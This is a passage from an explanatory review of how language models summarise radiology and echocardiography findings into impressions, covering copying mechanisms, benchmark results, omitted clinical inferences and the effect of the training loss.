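Most current language models are transformers with no separate copying component. They copy through attention heads, units that let the model use earlier words to predict the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one kind, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head makes C more likely.

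A transformer can use two attention heads to copy a phrase from the findings. Suppose the findings contain "Mean gradient 26 mmHg" and the model has just generated "Mean gradient". A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding word to the representation of each word in the findings, so the representation of "26" includes information about "gradient". The induction head uses the newly generated "gradient" to find "26" and raises its probability. The same process then raises the probability of "mmHg". The model can copy a long phrase into the impression this way, one token at a time, but it has no explicit generation probability to show whether it is copying.

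Disabling induction heads in small models weakens the models' ability to use patterns in their input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such work, notes that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models but follows the same core principle. There is good evidence that transformers can copy this way, but the experiments do not show which heads produce a copied sentence in a clinical impression.

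Godey and Artzi (2026) revived the pointer in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They argue that copying is harder for ordinary transformers than their attention heads suggest, because a narrow final layer has to turn every prediction into a choice among the whole vocabulary. They added a component that points to an earlier position in the text and mixed its output with the usual prediction, using a formula much like See and colleagues'. Their models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, learned faster than ordinary ones and, after fine-tuning, scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

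These results make it unlikely that a copying mechanism by itself prevents a model from reasoning. On long-document summarisation, the score rose from 8.4 to 14.0 and from 6.4 to 10.8 in two of the designs but fell from 11.8 to 10.2 in the third. Godey and Artzi did not test clinical reports.

### How much radiologists copy

In *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization*, Trienes, Youssef and colleagues (2023) measured novelty in two public collections of chest X-ray reports. In MIMIC-CXR, 73.4% of the word pairs in the impressions do not appear in the findings. The average impression there has 15 tokens and the average findings section has 56. In the smaller OpenI collection, the share is 86.8%. Impression C (76%) is close to the MIMIC-CXR figure. Impression A (17%) is far below the radiologists' impressions in both collections, although it summarises a different kind of examination.

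Novelty is best read as a generous upper limit on how much of an impression consists of inference, because some new word pairs involve no inference. Writing "cardiomegaly" for a mildly enlarged heart creates new pairs without adding information, as do stock phrases such as "No evidence of acute findings", which Trienes and colleagues found in many of the short impressions. The longer impressions repeated more of the findings. Other new pairs record events outside the report, such as a phone call to the referring doctor.

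Trienes and colleagues also tested how well pure copying could do under ideal conditions. Their selector uses the radiologist's actual impression to pick up to three sentences from the findings, choosing each one to raise the ROUGE score as much as possible. ROUGE scores measure word overlap between a summary and the reference, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. No real system could select sentences this way, because it would not have the impression. They compared the selector with BertExt, a trained model that selects sentences without access to the impression, and BertAbs, a trained model that writes its own. A second score measures whether the summary and the reference agree on 14 observations that a rule-based program looks for. All scores are out of 100.

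| System | ROUGE-1, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-1, OpenI | Observation score, MIMIC-CXR | Observation score, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector that has seen the answer | 44.0 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 53.5 |
| BertExt, selects sentences | 32.7 | 23.6 | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| BertAbs, writes new text | 48.4 | 62.0 | 47.3 | 39.3 |

Summaries made by copying whole sentences have a low maximum score on wording. Even though the selector could see the reference summary, it scored lower than a model that wrote its own text, and about half as much on OpenI. It selected no sentences for 15% of the OpenI reports.

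On the observation scores, however, the ideal selector beat BertAbs on both collections, and the ordinary selector also beat it on OpenI. A well-chosen copied sentence apparently conveys which abnormalities are present at least as well as a newly written one, so part of the low ROUGE ceiling reflects differences in wording that would not matter to a clinician. Still, the ideal selector scored only 55.1 out of 100, and the 14 observations do not cover advice or the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

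Choosing the right sentences also helps models that write their own summaries. When Trienes and colleagues guided such a model with the ideal selector's sentences, its ROUGE-1 rose from 46.3 to 58.8 on MIMIC-CXR and from 60.1 to 68.8 on OpenI. Their expert review of errors likewise found that the models' main weakness was choosing what to include.

### EchoGen: the same task for echocardiograms

Echocardiogram reports have longer findings than chest X-ray reports and include many measurements. In *EchoGen*, Tang, Kooragayalu and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for writing the echocardiogram impression, which they call the conclusion, from the findings. Its two datasets are EGMIMIC, with 44,085 reports on intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and EGCLEVER, with 13,000 reports on heart failure patients at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital.

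The two hospitals write conclusions differently. In EGMIMIC the findings are mostly clipped phrases, such as "Mild LA enlargement", which the conclusion expands into "The left atrium is mildly dilated". The conclusions average 150 tokens and the findings 173, so the conclusions condense very little. In EGCLEVER the findings are full sentences averaging 219 tokens, and the conclusions are short phrases averaging 72 tokens in total. In one EGCLEVER report the specialist shortened "The left atrium is mildly dilated" to "Left atrial dilatation", which lost the severity grade.

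Tang and colleagues compared five ways of producing a conclusion. TF-IDF finds the training report with the most similar findings and uses its conclusion. RandSent copies 12 sentences at random, and LexRank copies the 12 sentences most similar to the rest. FactExt joins all the facts it extracts from the findings. BART is a pretrained transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on pairs of findings and conclusions.

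They judged the results with ROUGE and a new score that compares facts. A program breaks each text into pairs of a concept and an attribute. For example, "Right ventricular chamber size and free wall motion are normal" becomes (right ventricular chamber size, normal) and (free wall motion, normal). A generated pair counts as correct if an automatic measure scores its similarity in meaning to some pair in the specialist's conclusion above 0.85. Precision is the share of generated facts that match the specialist's, recall is the share of the specialist's facts that the generated text contains, and F1 combines the two. The program looks for 55 common concepts and ignores words that express uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish possible from definite stenosis.

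| System | Fact recall, EGMIMIC | Fact F1, EGMIMIC | Fact recall, EGCLEVER | Fact F1, EGCLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 41.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| RandSent | 45.8 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 32.5 |
| LexRank | 47.5 | 48.3 | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| FactExt | 66.0 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 40.4 |
| BART | 66.4 | 67.9 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

BART had the best F1 by a wide margin at both hospitals. On EGMIMIC, its recall was almost identical to FactExt's, and its whole lead came from higher precision (72.0 against 48.8). It was better at leaving out facts that specialists left out, but covered about the same share of the facts they included. On EGCLEVER, BART led on both precision and recall.

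FactExt lists every fact in the findings, so its recall would be close to 100 if specialists only selected facts from the findings for their conclusions. Its recall was 66.0 on EGMIMIC and 50.6 on EGCLEVER. Tang and colleagues infer that the conclusions contain information that is not in the findings, and that writing them takes domain knowledge.

That is probably right, but the recall figures overstate it. The researchers checked the extraction program by hand on 25 reports and found that it had extracted 83.4% of the facts in the EGMIMIC findings and 73.1% of those in EGCLEVER, so missed facts might account for roughly half of the shortfall at each hospital. Rewording accounts for some of the rest, since a program may not match "fibrocalcific changes of the aortic valve" with "aortic valve calcification".

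TF-IDF's result on EGCLEVER is another reason to be cautious about the score. Reusing another patient's conclusion recovered more of the specialist's facts (60.2) than listing the patient's own findings did. Conclusions at that hospital evidently share a lot of stock content, and a model can raise its score by learning it.

BART's advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained it on reports from one hospital and tested it on reports from the other. Its fact F1 fell from 78.3 to 28.1 on EGCLEVER and from 67.9 to 24.9 on EGMIMIC. Both cross-hospital scores are lower than those for copying sentences at random. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that hospitals disagree about which information is important. The different writing styles must also have contributed, because a model trained to write full sentences will match short phrases poorly.

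Newer and larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. EchoGPT is a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on 95,506 Mayo Clinic echocardiogram reports. Its scores fell when its developers tested it on 1,000 MIMIC reports, according to the review *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine*. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* describes a model trained at one San Francisco hospital and tested at another. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, fell from 46.51 to 40.74 for CT, from 44.2 to 37.89 for ultrasound and from 50.96 to 24.61 for MRI.

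Tang and colleagues asked two physicians, from neurology and pulmonary critical care, to compare BART's conclusions with the specialists' on 50 EGMIMIC reports. The physicians saw the findings and the two conclusions in random order. They chose the better conclusion or declared a tie on fluency, factual consistency and overall quality. On each criterion, both preferred the specialist's conclusion for about half the reports. For roughly another 20%, one preferred it and the other declared a tie.

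This is modest evidence that BART fell short of specialists in 2022. Neither physician was a cardiologist, and the reports came from the hospital whose conclusions condense the findings least. The comparison also did not record why a physician preferred one text, so a missing diagnosis and a wrong measurement would have counted against BART in the same way.

### Recent clinical models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often a fine-tuned clinical model copies from the findings when it writes an impression. Evaluations usually measure overlap with the specialist's impression or rely on clinicians' ratings, and neither gives a copying rate.

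The closest evidence comes from a master's thesis, *Radiology Report Summarization with Large Language Models* (Idlbi, 2025). Idlbi fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write chest X-ray impressions from findings, then trained the same model to shorten impressions, using 174 from cancer patients' scans, each paired with a shorter version. On this second task, some of the model's summaries were good, some were misleading, and some copied the original impression word for word.

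Idlbi then gave the model chest X-ray findings again. Its RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical entities and relations in two texts, had dropped from 39.01 to 13.24 against the radiologists' impressions. Against the findings it was 25.68, so the model's impressions now resembled the findings more than the radiologists' impressions. The second-stage examples mostly shortened a text while keeping its wording, and the model seems to have done the same with the findings. T5, a smaller model, went through the same two stages, but its score barely changed, from 40.73 to 40.55. The result shows that this can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does.

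Outside medicine, *Not too long do read* (2025) compared how people and several recent language models summarise scientific abstracts in one line. The people used more word sequences that were not in the abstract than any of the models did, so the gap that See and colleagues found in 2017 has not closed for that task. However, a scientific abstract already states its conclusions, which a findings section often doesn't.

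### When copying is enough

Copying works well when the findings already contain the conclusion. One abdominal X-ray report in Zhang and colleagues' data describes a widened small bowel and "multiple air-fluid levels, suggesting bowel obstruction". The radiologist's impression copies this almost word for word, along with the finding that there is no free gas in the abdomen. Only 2 of its 15 word pairs (13%) are new, a lower share than in impression A. It is still a good impression because the copied words include the diagnosis and its hedge. An extractive system, which can only select sentences, chose the sentence about the widened bowel and left out the obstruction.

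Measurements are also usually better copied than reworded, since a paraphrase of "0.8 cm²" can only lose precision. In some cases the reader also needs an interpretation. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rating form for summaries of clinical notes. The form sensibly has the rater first decide whether the summary needs any abstraction, and skip the question about synthesis if it doesn't.

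The form's example shows why the decision can be difficult. It lists a patient's HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 9.2%, a metformin prescription and the patient's admission of not following dietary advice. The synthesised version is "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes". This is far more useful to a busy doctor, but the list does not include missed medication or establish the causal link stated by "due to". A careful rater might therefore accept "poorly controlled diabetes" and question the rest.

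Copying misleads when the conclusion depends on several observations together and the summary includes only some of them. In the constructed echocardiogram, the gradient has to be interpreted with the valve area and the stroke volume. Zhang and colleagues' paper has a simpler example, a normal ankle X-ray of a patient with swelling and pain. The radiologist wrote "normal left ankle radiographs", and none of the three word pairs in that phrase appear in the findings. The extractive system copied a single observation, "there is no joint effusion".

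The copied sentence is true, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the ankle is broken. No other single sentence from the findings would have been enough either, because the ankle is normal only if every observation in the findings is normal. Copying all the observations into the impression would have let the doctor draw that conclusion, but the impression would then have been as long as the findings.

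A pointer-generator network that read only the findings wrote "normal right ankle". The ankle was normal, but it was the left one, and the side appears only in the background section. Zhang and colleagues designed a version that also reads the background, and it wrote "normal radiographs of the left ankle".

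## The clinical inferences that summaries leave out

The copied sentence about the ankle was accurate, but the doctor needed the conclusion that the ankle was normal. Specialists draw several other kinds of conclusion in an impression. Each depends on different information, so a model may be good at one kind and rarely produce another.

### Six kinds of inference

The table below gives a short example of each kind. The normal study example comes from Zhang and colleagues. The examples of conclusions about change, the referrer's question and follow-up come from Trienes and colleagues' annotation guide for an error analysis. The guide gives only the impressions, so the information beside them is a plausible reconstruction. The other two examples are invented.

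| Kind of inference | What the specialist knows | What the specialist concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis that links several findings | A brain mass with a rim that takes up contrast and a centre in which water diffuses poorly | Probable abscess |
| Severity grade | Left ventricular ejection fraction 33% | Moderately reduced left ventricular function |
| Normal study | No fracture or dislocation, normal joint spaces and normal mineralization in both shoulders | Unremarkable radiographs of both shoulders |
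| Change since an earlier study | A clear left lung base today and an opacity there on the previous X-ray | The opacity has resolved |
| Answer to the referrer's question | Clear lungs in a patient with a cough and an asthma flare | Nothing acute that explains the symptoms |
| Follow-up advice | No visible air around the lungs, on an X-ray that leaves some doubt | Repeat the X-ray later today |

Grading is the most mechanical of these inferences. Echocardiographers class an ejection fraction of 30 to 40% as moderately reduced, so a program could look up the grade in a table. Diagnosis takes more judgement because some findings are stronger evidence than others. For example, abscesses and some brain tumours both have a bright rim around a dead centre, and poor diffusion is the main finding that favours an abscess, since pus is thick. Calling a study normal also requires knowing what a full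 examination would have covered.

A model can make all three of these inferences from the findings and medical knowledge, so they can be faithful in the narrow sense. The other three often need more information. If the findings describe only today's lungs, a model given nothing else cannot infer that an opacity has gone. Radiologists often mention the comparison in the findings, and then the model only has to repeat it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the findings recorded that the small bowel had widened since the previous study, and the model took the date of that study from the background section.

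The referrer's question is also usually in the background section. Trienes and colleagues found 1,033 chest X-ray reports in the MIMIC-CXR training data with identically worded normal findings but 34 different impressions. One impression adds that there is no displaced fracture and suggests dedicated rib images if the concern remains, presumably because the referrer had asked about a rib injury. A model given only the findings would not have had this information, and if it had written the same advice for all 1,033 patients, it would nearly always have been wrong.

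Follow-up advice depends on accepted practice and often on what the patient's own doctors have already arranged, and not every impression needs it.

A model might therefore omit a change or recommendation because it lacks the information, and omit a diagnosis or grade even though it has everything it needs. The second failure is more interesting, but most error counts combine the two.

### Omissions by earlier systems

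Zhang and colleagues compared 100 impressions written by their 2018 network with the reference impressions. They judged 63 of the network's impressions to be good. They found that 24 lacked clinically important information, eight contained something inaccurate or unsupported, six were ungrammatical and four were repetitive. The error counts overlap because one impression could have several errors.

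Missing information was three times as common as inaccurate information, but it included more than missing inferences. Zhang and colleagues give an example of missing information from a spine X-ray on which the lowest lumbar vertebra had slipped very slightly backwards. The radiologist recorded the slip in the findings and repeated it in the impression. The model wrote "no acute bony or articular abnormality", a stock phrase for an unremarkable study. The model failed at selection, since it left out a stated observation and added a conclusion.

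The clearest example of a missing diagnosis is one that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate ungrammatical output. For the shoulder with a calcified rotator cuff, the radiologist suggested calcific tendinitis, but the model wrote "calcification acute bony or joint abnormality". It is unclear whether this example also counts among the 24. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the model missed follow-up advice.

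In a separate blind test, a radiologist compared the model's impressions with the human ones for 100 other reports. The radiologist preferred the human impression 33 times and the model's 16 times, and found them about equal 51 times. The radiologist gave only these preferences, so it is unclear how many of the model's 33 losses were due to a missing conclusion.

Trienes and colleagues divided errors much more finely, into 11 categories. They ran four systems on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports. BertAbs receives only the findings. GSum also receives key sentences that another model selected from the findings, and WGSum receives a graph of the clinical terms in them. WGSum+CL is a refined version of WGSum. Six senior medical students marked the differences between each generated impression and the radiologist's. Three students assessed each impression, for a total of 1,200 assessments, and the researchers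 kept the errors that at least two of the three marked.

| Share of the 100 reports with the error | BertAbs | GSum | WGSum | WGSum+CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted finding or interpretation | 52% | 43% | 48% | 47% |
| Omitted comparison with an earlier study | 19% | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Omitted communication or follow-up | 19% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Added finding or interpretation | 44% | 57% | 50% | 46% |
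| Added communication or follow-up | 5% | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong severity | 6% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| No error | 20% | 18% | 14% | 22% |

Omissions and additions were both far more common than errors about findings that appeared in both impressions. Guidance slightly reduced omissions, but only WGSum+CL did so without a clear increase in additions.

None of the 11 categories isolates missing inferences. In the first row of the table, an omitted pleural effusion, which a model could have copied, counts the same as an omitted diagnosis. In one example from the annotation guide, the radiologist wrote that an opacity at the left lung base had resolved, followed by "COPD" (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways). The model replaced both the diagnosis and the judgement of change with a true but generic sentence, "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality". Annotators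 are told to mark a missing interpretation, a missing comparison and an added finding. According to the guide, the model's sentence does not contradict the radiologist's, because COPD is not an acute disease.

The row for communication and follow-up is also mixed. The guide's examples include a recommendation to repeat the X-ray later the same day, which a model might have learned to suggest, and notes that the radiologist telephoned a colleague, which no model could infer from the findings. The systems sometimes invented such notes, as when WGSum wrote that one patient's referring physician "was paged at 4:45 p.m."

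The severity row covers only findings that both impressions mention. It includes cases where the grades differ and cases where only one impression gives a grade.

The categories still set rough upper limits. Diagnoses or judgements of normality were missing from at most 43 to 52% of these impressions, and probably from far fewer, since many omissions must have been ordinary observations. Follow-up advice was missing from at most 16 to 19%, and grades from at most 6 to 9%. The limit for missing comparisons, 15 to 19%, is less reliable because the students often disagreed about them. Their agreement was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for omitted findings and 0.83 for omitted communications. All of these limits also assume that the radiologist's impression is complete, so a diagnosis that the radiologist left out would not count as missing.

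Trienes and colleagues checked the added findings and interpretations with RadNLI, a program that classifies whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Depending on the system, the report's findings supported 32 to 35% of these additions and contradicted 23 to 29%. So about a third of the additions were real, but the radiologist had chosen to leave them out. These shares are approximate because RadNLI was right on only 77.8% of a hand-labelled test set.

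These systems date from 2018 to 2022 and are small by current standards, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But they suggest that deciding what to conclude and report was harder for the systems than describing it accurately.

### Fine-tuned large language models

Later studies of fine-tuned models report much better results, but they mostly measure whether clinicians would accept the impression. The largest, *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o for CT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), trained a model called LLM-RadSum on 956,219 reports from one hospital. It tested the model on 106,247 other reports from that hospital and 17,091 from four others. Three senior radiologists and two clinicians assessed the impressions that LLM-RadSum and GPT-4o, a general model, wrote for 1,800 of the test reports.

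LLM-RadSum matched the wording of the radiologists' impressions far better than GPT-4o did, with a median score of 0.58 against 0.30. The score measures the longest shared sequence of words, and 1 is a perfect match. On the full test sets, LLM-RadSum's median was 0.75 at its own hospital but 0.44 at the other four.

Carey reports in *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* that readers judged 88.9% of LLM-RadSum's impressions completely consistent with the report, compared with 43.1% of GPT-4o's. They considered 81.5% of LLM-RadSum's impressions safe to sign without changes, while about three quarters of GPT-4o's had minor errors that needed small edits.

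Those are good results for LLM-RadSum, but they show little about clinical inference. Impression A, which copied the echocardiogram observations and gave no diagnosis, would also be completely consistent with its report. A missing diagnosis could have lowered the readers' ratings of safety and clinical use, but so would a wrong measurement. Either fault could explain why 333 of the 1,800 impressions were not ready to sign. Merel Huisman, a radiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, advised treating the model as a research output rather than a step towards a usable medical device.

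The 2026 comparison by Phadke and colleagues comes closer to the question. Its fine-tuned model was trained on two to five years of reports by each of the four participating radiologists. The model's input included the reason for the scan as well as the findings, so it had some information about what the referrer wanted to know.

Each radiologist then rated the impressions for 50 of their own cases. They scored their own impressions 2.87 out of 3 for completeness and the fine-tuned model's 2.74, a small but statistically significant difference. Independent radiologists saw a smaller gap (2.73 against 2.66), which could easily be chance. The original radiologists may have been better at noticing when a point they cared about was missing, but they may also have preferred their own habits. Length may also have influenced the ratings, since both groups rated the general model's much longer impressions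 the most complete.

Readers could also explain their preferences, and did so in 150 of 680 ratings. One researcher sorted these comments into themes. Half were about the level of detail, 24% about clarity, specificity or prioritization, and 12% about the presence of recommendations or clinical inference. Some readers therefore mentioned inference unprompted, though rarely. The comments can't show how often summaries left out inferences, because most ratings had no comment and the last theme includes recommendations and inferences that readers liked or disliked, as well as ones they missed.

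The independent radiologists barely agreed about correctness (0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the oncologists agreed slightly less than chance would predict about clinical usefulness (−0.09). If experts disagree this much about whether an impression is useful, average ratings are not a reliable way to tell whether it lacks a conclusion.

### A direct test on lymphoma scans

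A more informative method is to pick one inference with a known answer and check whether the model gets it right. The Deauville score is well suited to this. Doctors use it to judge how well lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is responding to treatment. The patient has a PET scan after an injection of radioactive sugar, which active cancer takes up strongly. The reader compares the uptake in the affected areas with the uptake in two reference areas, the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) and the liver. *Recent Updates of PET in Lymphoma* gives the scale:

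- 1: no uptake above background
- 2: uptake no higher than in the mediastinum
- 3: uptake higher than in the mediastinum but no higher than in the liver
- 4: uptake moderately higher than in the liver
- 5: uptake markedly higher than in the liver, or new lesions

"Markedly" means about two to three times the highest value in normal liver. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a lymph node measures 3.9, the mediastinum 1.6 and the liver 2.5. The node is above the liver but below twice its value (5.0), so the score is 4. If the scan also showed a new lesion, the score would be 5, unless the reader thought the lesion was unlikely to be lymphoma and marked it X. The score therefore depends on the reader's judgement about new lesions as well as on the measurements.

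A high score at the end of treatment may lead to more treatment. Inflammation can also raise uptake, so the same review advises a biopsy or another scan before treating further.

*Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether fine-tuned models could assign the Deauville score, using 405 whole-body PET reports in which the physician had given the score in the impression. In 34 of these reports, the findings also contained the score. The researchers deleted it there so that the models had to work it out from the described uptake instead of copying it.

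The researchers did not force the models to give a score, and they excluded impressions without one when they calculated accuracy. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the scores that a model gives are right, but it removes the impressions that leave out the inference. All the models but one still had at least 250 cases to evaluate, so a model could have left out the score in as many as 155 of the 405 reports (38%) without affecting its accuracy.

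The exception was the pointer-generator network, which had fewer than 250 usable cases and so apparently left out the score in more than 155. This fits the idea that a network designed to copy is less likely to write a conclusion that isn't in the findings. The evidence is weak, though, because the pointer-generator is also an older design than the other models and may have been worse in general.

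### General models with written instructions

Studies of prompted models have tested diagnosis more directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, gave ten openly available models the findings of 4,293 brain MRI reports from three Chinese hospitals. The models had to choose each report's diagnoses from a list of 15 brain disorders and "normal". Two neuroradiologists had checked the reports' 9,973 diagnoses against the patients' records. A model got a report right only if its list of diagnoses matched the neuroradiologists' exactly.

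The best model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 that writes out intermediate steps before answering. It was right on 87.1% of reports. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are the easiest for a hospital to fine-tune itself, were right on only about 30%.

DeepSeek-R1 did this well only when it received a short clinical history and findings that another model had rewritten in a standard form. From the radiologist's original text, its accuracy was 72.0%. The history gives a model information that the findings lack, such as an old cancer that makes a metastasis more likely. The effect of the rewriting is harder to interpret. The rewriting model was instructed to write concise summaries that matched each possible impression, so it may have done part of the inference itself, though specialists who checked 500 rewritten reports found errors in only nine.

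More than half of the diagnoses were also fairly close to plain observations. White-matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots on the scan, made up 30% of them, and cerebral atrophy, or shrinkage of the brain, made up 22%. A model could often get these by restating the findings. The harder diagnoses varied a lot. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.987 out of 1 at recognising normal scans and 0.595 at recognising inflammatory demyelination, the group of diseases that includes multiple sclerosis. (The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when a model finds most true cases with few false alarms.)

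When Wang and colleagues allowed the model three candidates for each diagnosis, its accuracy rose to 97.6%. A list of three is useful to a radiologist choosing among possibilities, but an impression that always listed three would be less useful to a referring doctor.

Six radiologists then diagnosed 500 other reports from the findings text, first alone and, at least six weeks later, with DeepSeek-R1's answers and reasoning. Their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%. Trained readers also struggled to recover the diagnosis from the findings alone, so some missing inferences may be due to thin findings rather than a weak model. With the model's help, readers changed an average of 128 diagnoses each, 104 correctly and 24 wrongly.

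The benchmark covers only two of the six kinds of inference, diagnosis and normality. Wang and colleagues excluded scans done for comparison with an earlier MRI, so it contains no judgements of change. They also excluded cases with an uncertain diagnosis, where a specialist would write "possible" and suggest another test. The constructed aortic valve patient would not have qualified for the benchmark. Still, the study is good evidence that a large reasoning model can infer many diagnoses from written findings when asked, and newer models would probably do better.

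Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, gave nine models the findings of 300 Chinese reports on patients with confirmed or suspected lung cancer (100 each from CT, PET-CT and ultrasound) and asked them to write the impressions. Some prompts included one or three example reports, and others had none. Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist scored the impressions of the five commercial models from 1 to 5. The table shows the highest average score that any model reached with any prompt.

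| Criterion | CT | PET-CT | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.80 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Correctness | 4.33 | 3.73 | 4.16 |
| Could replace the radiologist's impression | 3.54 | 2.99 | 3.71 |

Completeness here measures how much of the radiologist's impression a summary covers, so a high score suggests that the models rarely missed a diagnosis the radiologist had given. Scores on all three criteria were lowest for PET-CT reports, which have the longest findings. The clinicians also disagreed widely on whether the summaries could replace the radiologist's impression. One gave no model an average above 2.97, while another gave one model as much as 4.56 on ultrasound.

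The study can't show whether the models gave good follow-up advice. Their outputs often included such advice, but Hu and colleagues removed it by hand before scoring, along with explanations and disclaimers, because they considered it unrelated to the impression. Radiologists in other hospitals treat such advice as part of the impression.

The most relevant echocardiography study is small. In *Automated generation of echocardiography reports using artificial intelligence*, Syryca, Gräßer and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the measurements and brief clinical details of 13 fictional and eight real cases and asked for findings, an interpretation and recommendations. Two cardiologists scored each report together, with up to five points for accuracy and three for recommendations. They judged 18 of the 21 reports fully acceptable and the other three borderline.

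They also checked the 299 individual measurements and found that ChatGPT had misinterpreted 16 (5.3%):

- Six abnormal values had no severity grade. Four were thickened heart walls in four different patients, and the other two were in one patient with an enlarged and weak left ventricle.
- Four borderline values had the wrong grade.
- Six conclusions relied too much on a single value, such as an estimate of a leaking tricuspid valve from one pressure reading.

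Ungraded values made up 2% of all measurements and affected four patients in 21. The rate among abnormal values must have been higher, because normal values need no grade. The patient with the weak ventricle had an ejection fraction of 33% and a ventricle 68 mm across. A cardiologist could grade both numbers immediately, but a general practitioner might not know how serious they are.

One fictional patient closely resembles the constructed example in this report. The patient had low-flow aortic stenosis with a valve area of 0.8 cm², a mean gradient of 23 mmHg, an ejection fraction of 30% and a stroke volume index of 32 mL/m². The only error Syryca and colleagues list for this patient is an ungraded wall thickness, so ChatGPT apparently did not mistake the low gradient for mild or moderate disease. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the prompt explicitly asked for an interpretation.

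The brain MRI benchmark required its models to name a diagnosis, so its results also measure whether a model can make an inference, not whether it would include one in an ordinary impression. Most evidence on fine-tuned models has the opposite limitation, because researchers let the models write impressions in the specialists' style and then asked clinicians whether the results were acceptable. None of these studies gives a fine-tuned model and its original version the same diagnostic test, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to draw a conclusion or whether the model could still do so if asked.

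### Copying and missing inferences in the same impressions

No study appears to have measured both copying and missing inferences in the same set of generated impressions. Trienes and colleagues came close by counting what models left out, but they measured copying only by radiologists, not by the models. The claim that a model copies instead of inferring therefore rests on individual examples and on results from separate studies.

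The most extreme examples come from Hu and colleagues. ChatGLM, a six-billion-parameter model, sometimes produced no impression at all, usually because it repeated the last part of the prompt, which contained the findings. When the prompt included three example reports, the model gave no impression for 15 of the 100 ultrasound reports. A clinician would spot these failures immediately.

Zhang and colleagues' paper has a subtler example, from a chest X-ray. The findings describe emphysema (damaged, overinflated lungs), scarring in the lower lobes and the results of old heart surgery, with no consolidation, large effusion or pneumothorax. The radiologist concluded that the heart and lungs had no acute abnormality and that the lung disease was stable. The model, which had never trained on reports from that hospital, wrote "stable postsurgical changes of the chest as described above. no evidence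 of pneumothorax."

In the model's impression, 4 of the 11 word pairs (36%) are new, compared with 5 of 10 (50%) in the radiologist's. Three of the radiologist's new pairs come from the conclusion that nothing acute was wrong, which the model left out. Three of the model's come from "as described above", which refers the reader back to the findings. The model copied more and inferred less in this case, but the difference in novelty is modest, and a single example cannot establish a pattern.

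Researchers could test this pattern without building a new model. Trienes and colleagues released their annotations for all 400 generated impressions, and approved researchers can get the matching findings from MIMIC-CXR. With both, researchers could measure how much each impression copies and check whether the ones that copy most also omit the most. Clinicians would first need to review the omitted findings and interpretations again, because the existing labels do not distinguish an effusion that a model could have copied from a diagnosis that it had to infer.

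## Why fine-tuned models copy and fail to infer

A fine-tuned model might repeat an observation and leave out the conclusion because of the way training scores each word, conflicting reference impressions, missing patient information, stock phrases, pressure to be brief or a lack of medical knowledge. More than one of these may affect the same impression. There is little direct evidence, because the best experiments used news articles or models that write reports from images, and none compares all the causes on impressions.

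### How the training loss treats a diagnosis

Fine-tuning lowers the sum of −log P over the words of the reference impression. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, divide that sum by the number of words to get the average per word, called the loss.

With natural logarithms, a word that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum. A word at 0.1 adds 2.303.

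In a made-up 20-word impression, 17 words appear in the findings and the other three, "severe aortic stenosis", state the diagnosis. Suppose the model starts by giving each word a probability of 0.1 and raises it to 0.9 once it has learned to predict that word.

| What the model has learned | Loss from the 17 copied words | Loss from the 3 diagnostic words | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.1 | 6.9 | 2.30 |
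| The diagnosis only | 39.1 | 0.3 | 1.97 |
| Copying only | 1.8 | 6.9 | 0.43 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.11 |

Learning to copy removes 81% of the loss, and learning the diagnosis removes 14%. Copying also helps on every training pair, whereas knowing when to write "severe aortic stenosis" helps only with patients who have it. A model should therefore learn to copy first.

The model in the example may still learn the diagnosis, because once it can copy, the three diagnostic words account for 79% of the remaining loss. Logarithmic loss, −log p, rises steeply as p approaches zero, so it puts a lot of pressure on words that the model finds unlikely. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compared it with the simpler loss −p, which lacks this property. Logarithmic loss fitted the training data better when the pretrained model's expectations suited the task poorly, apparently because it emphasised the unlikely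 words.

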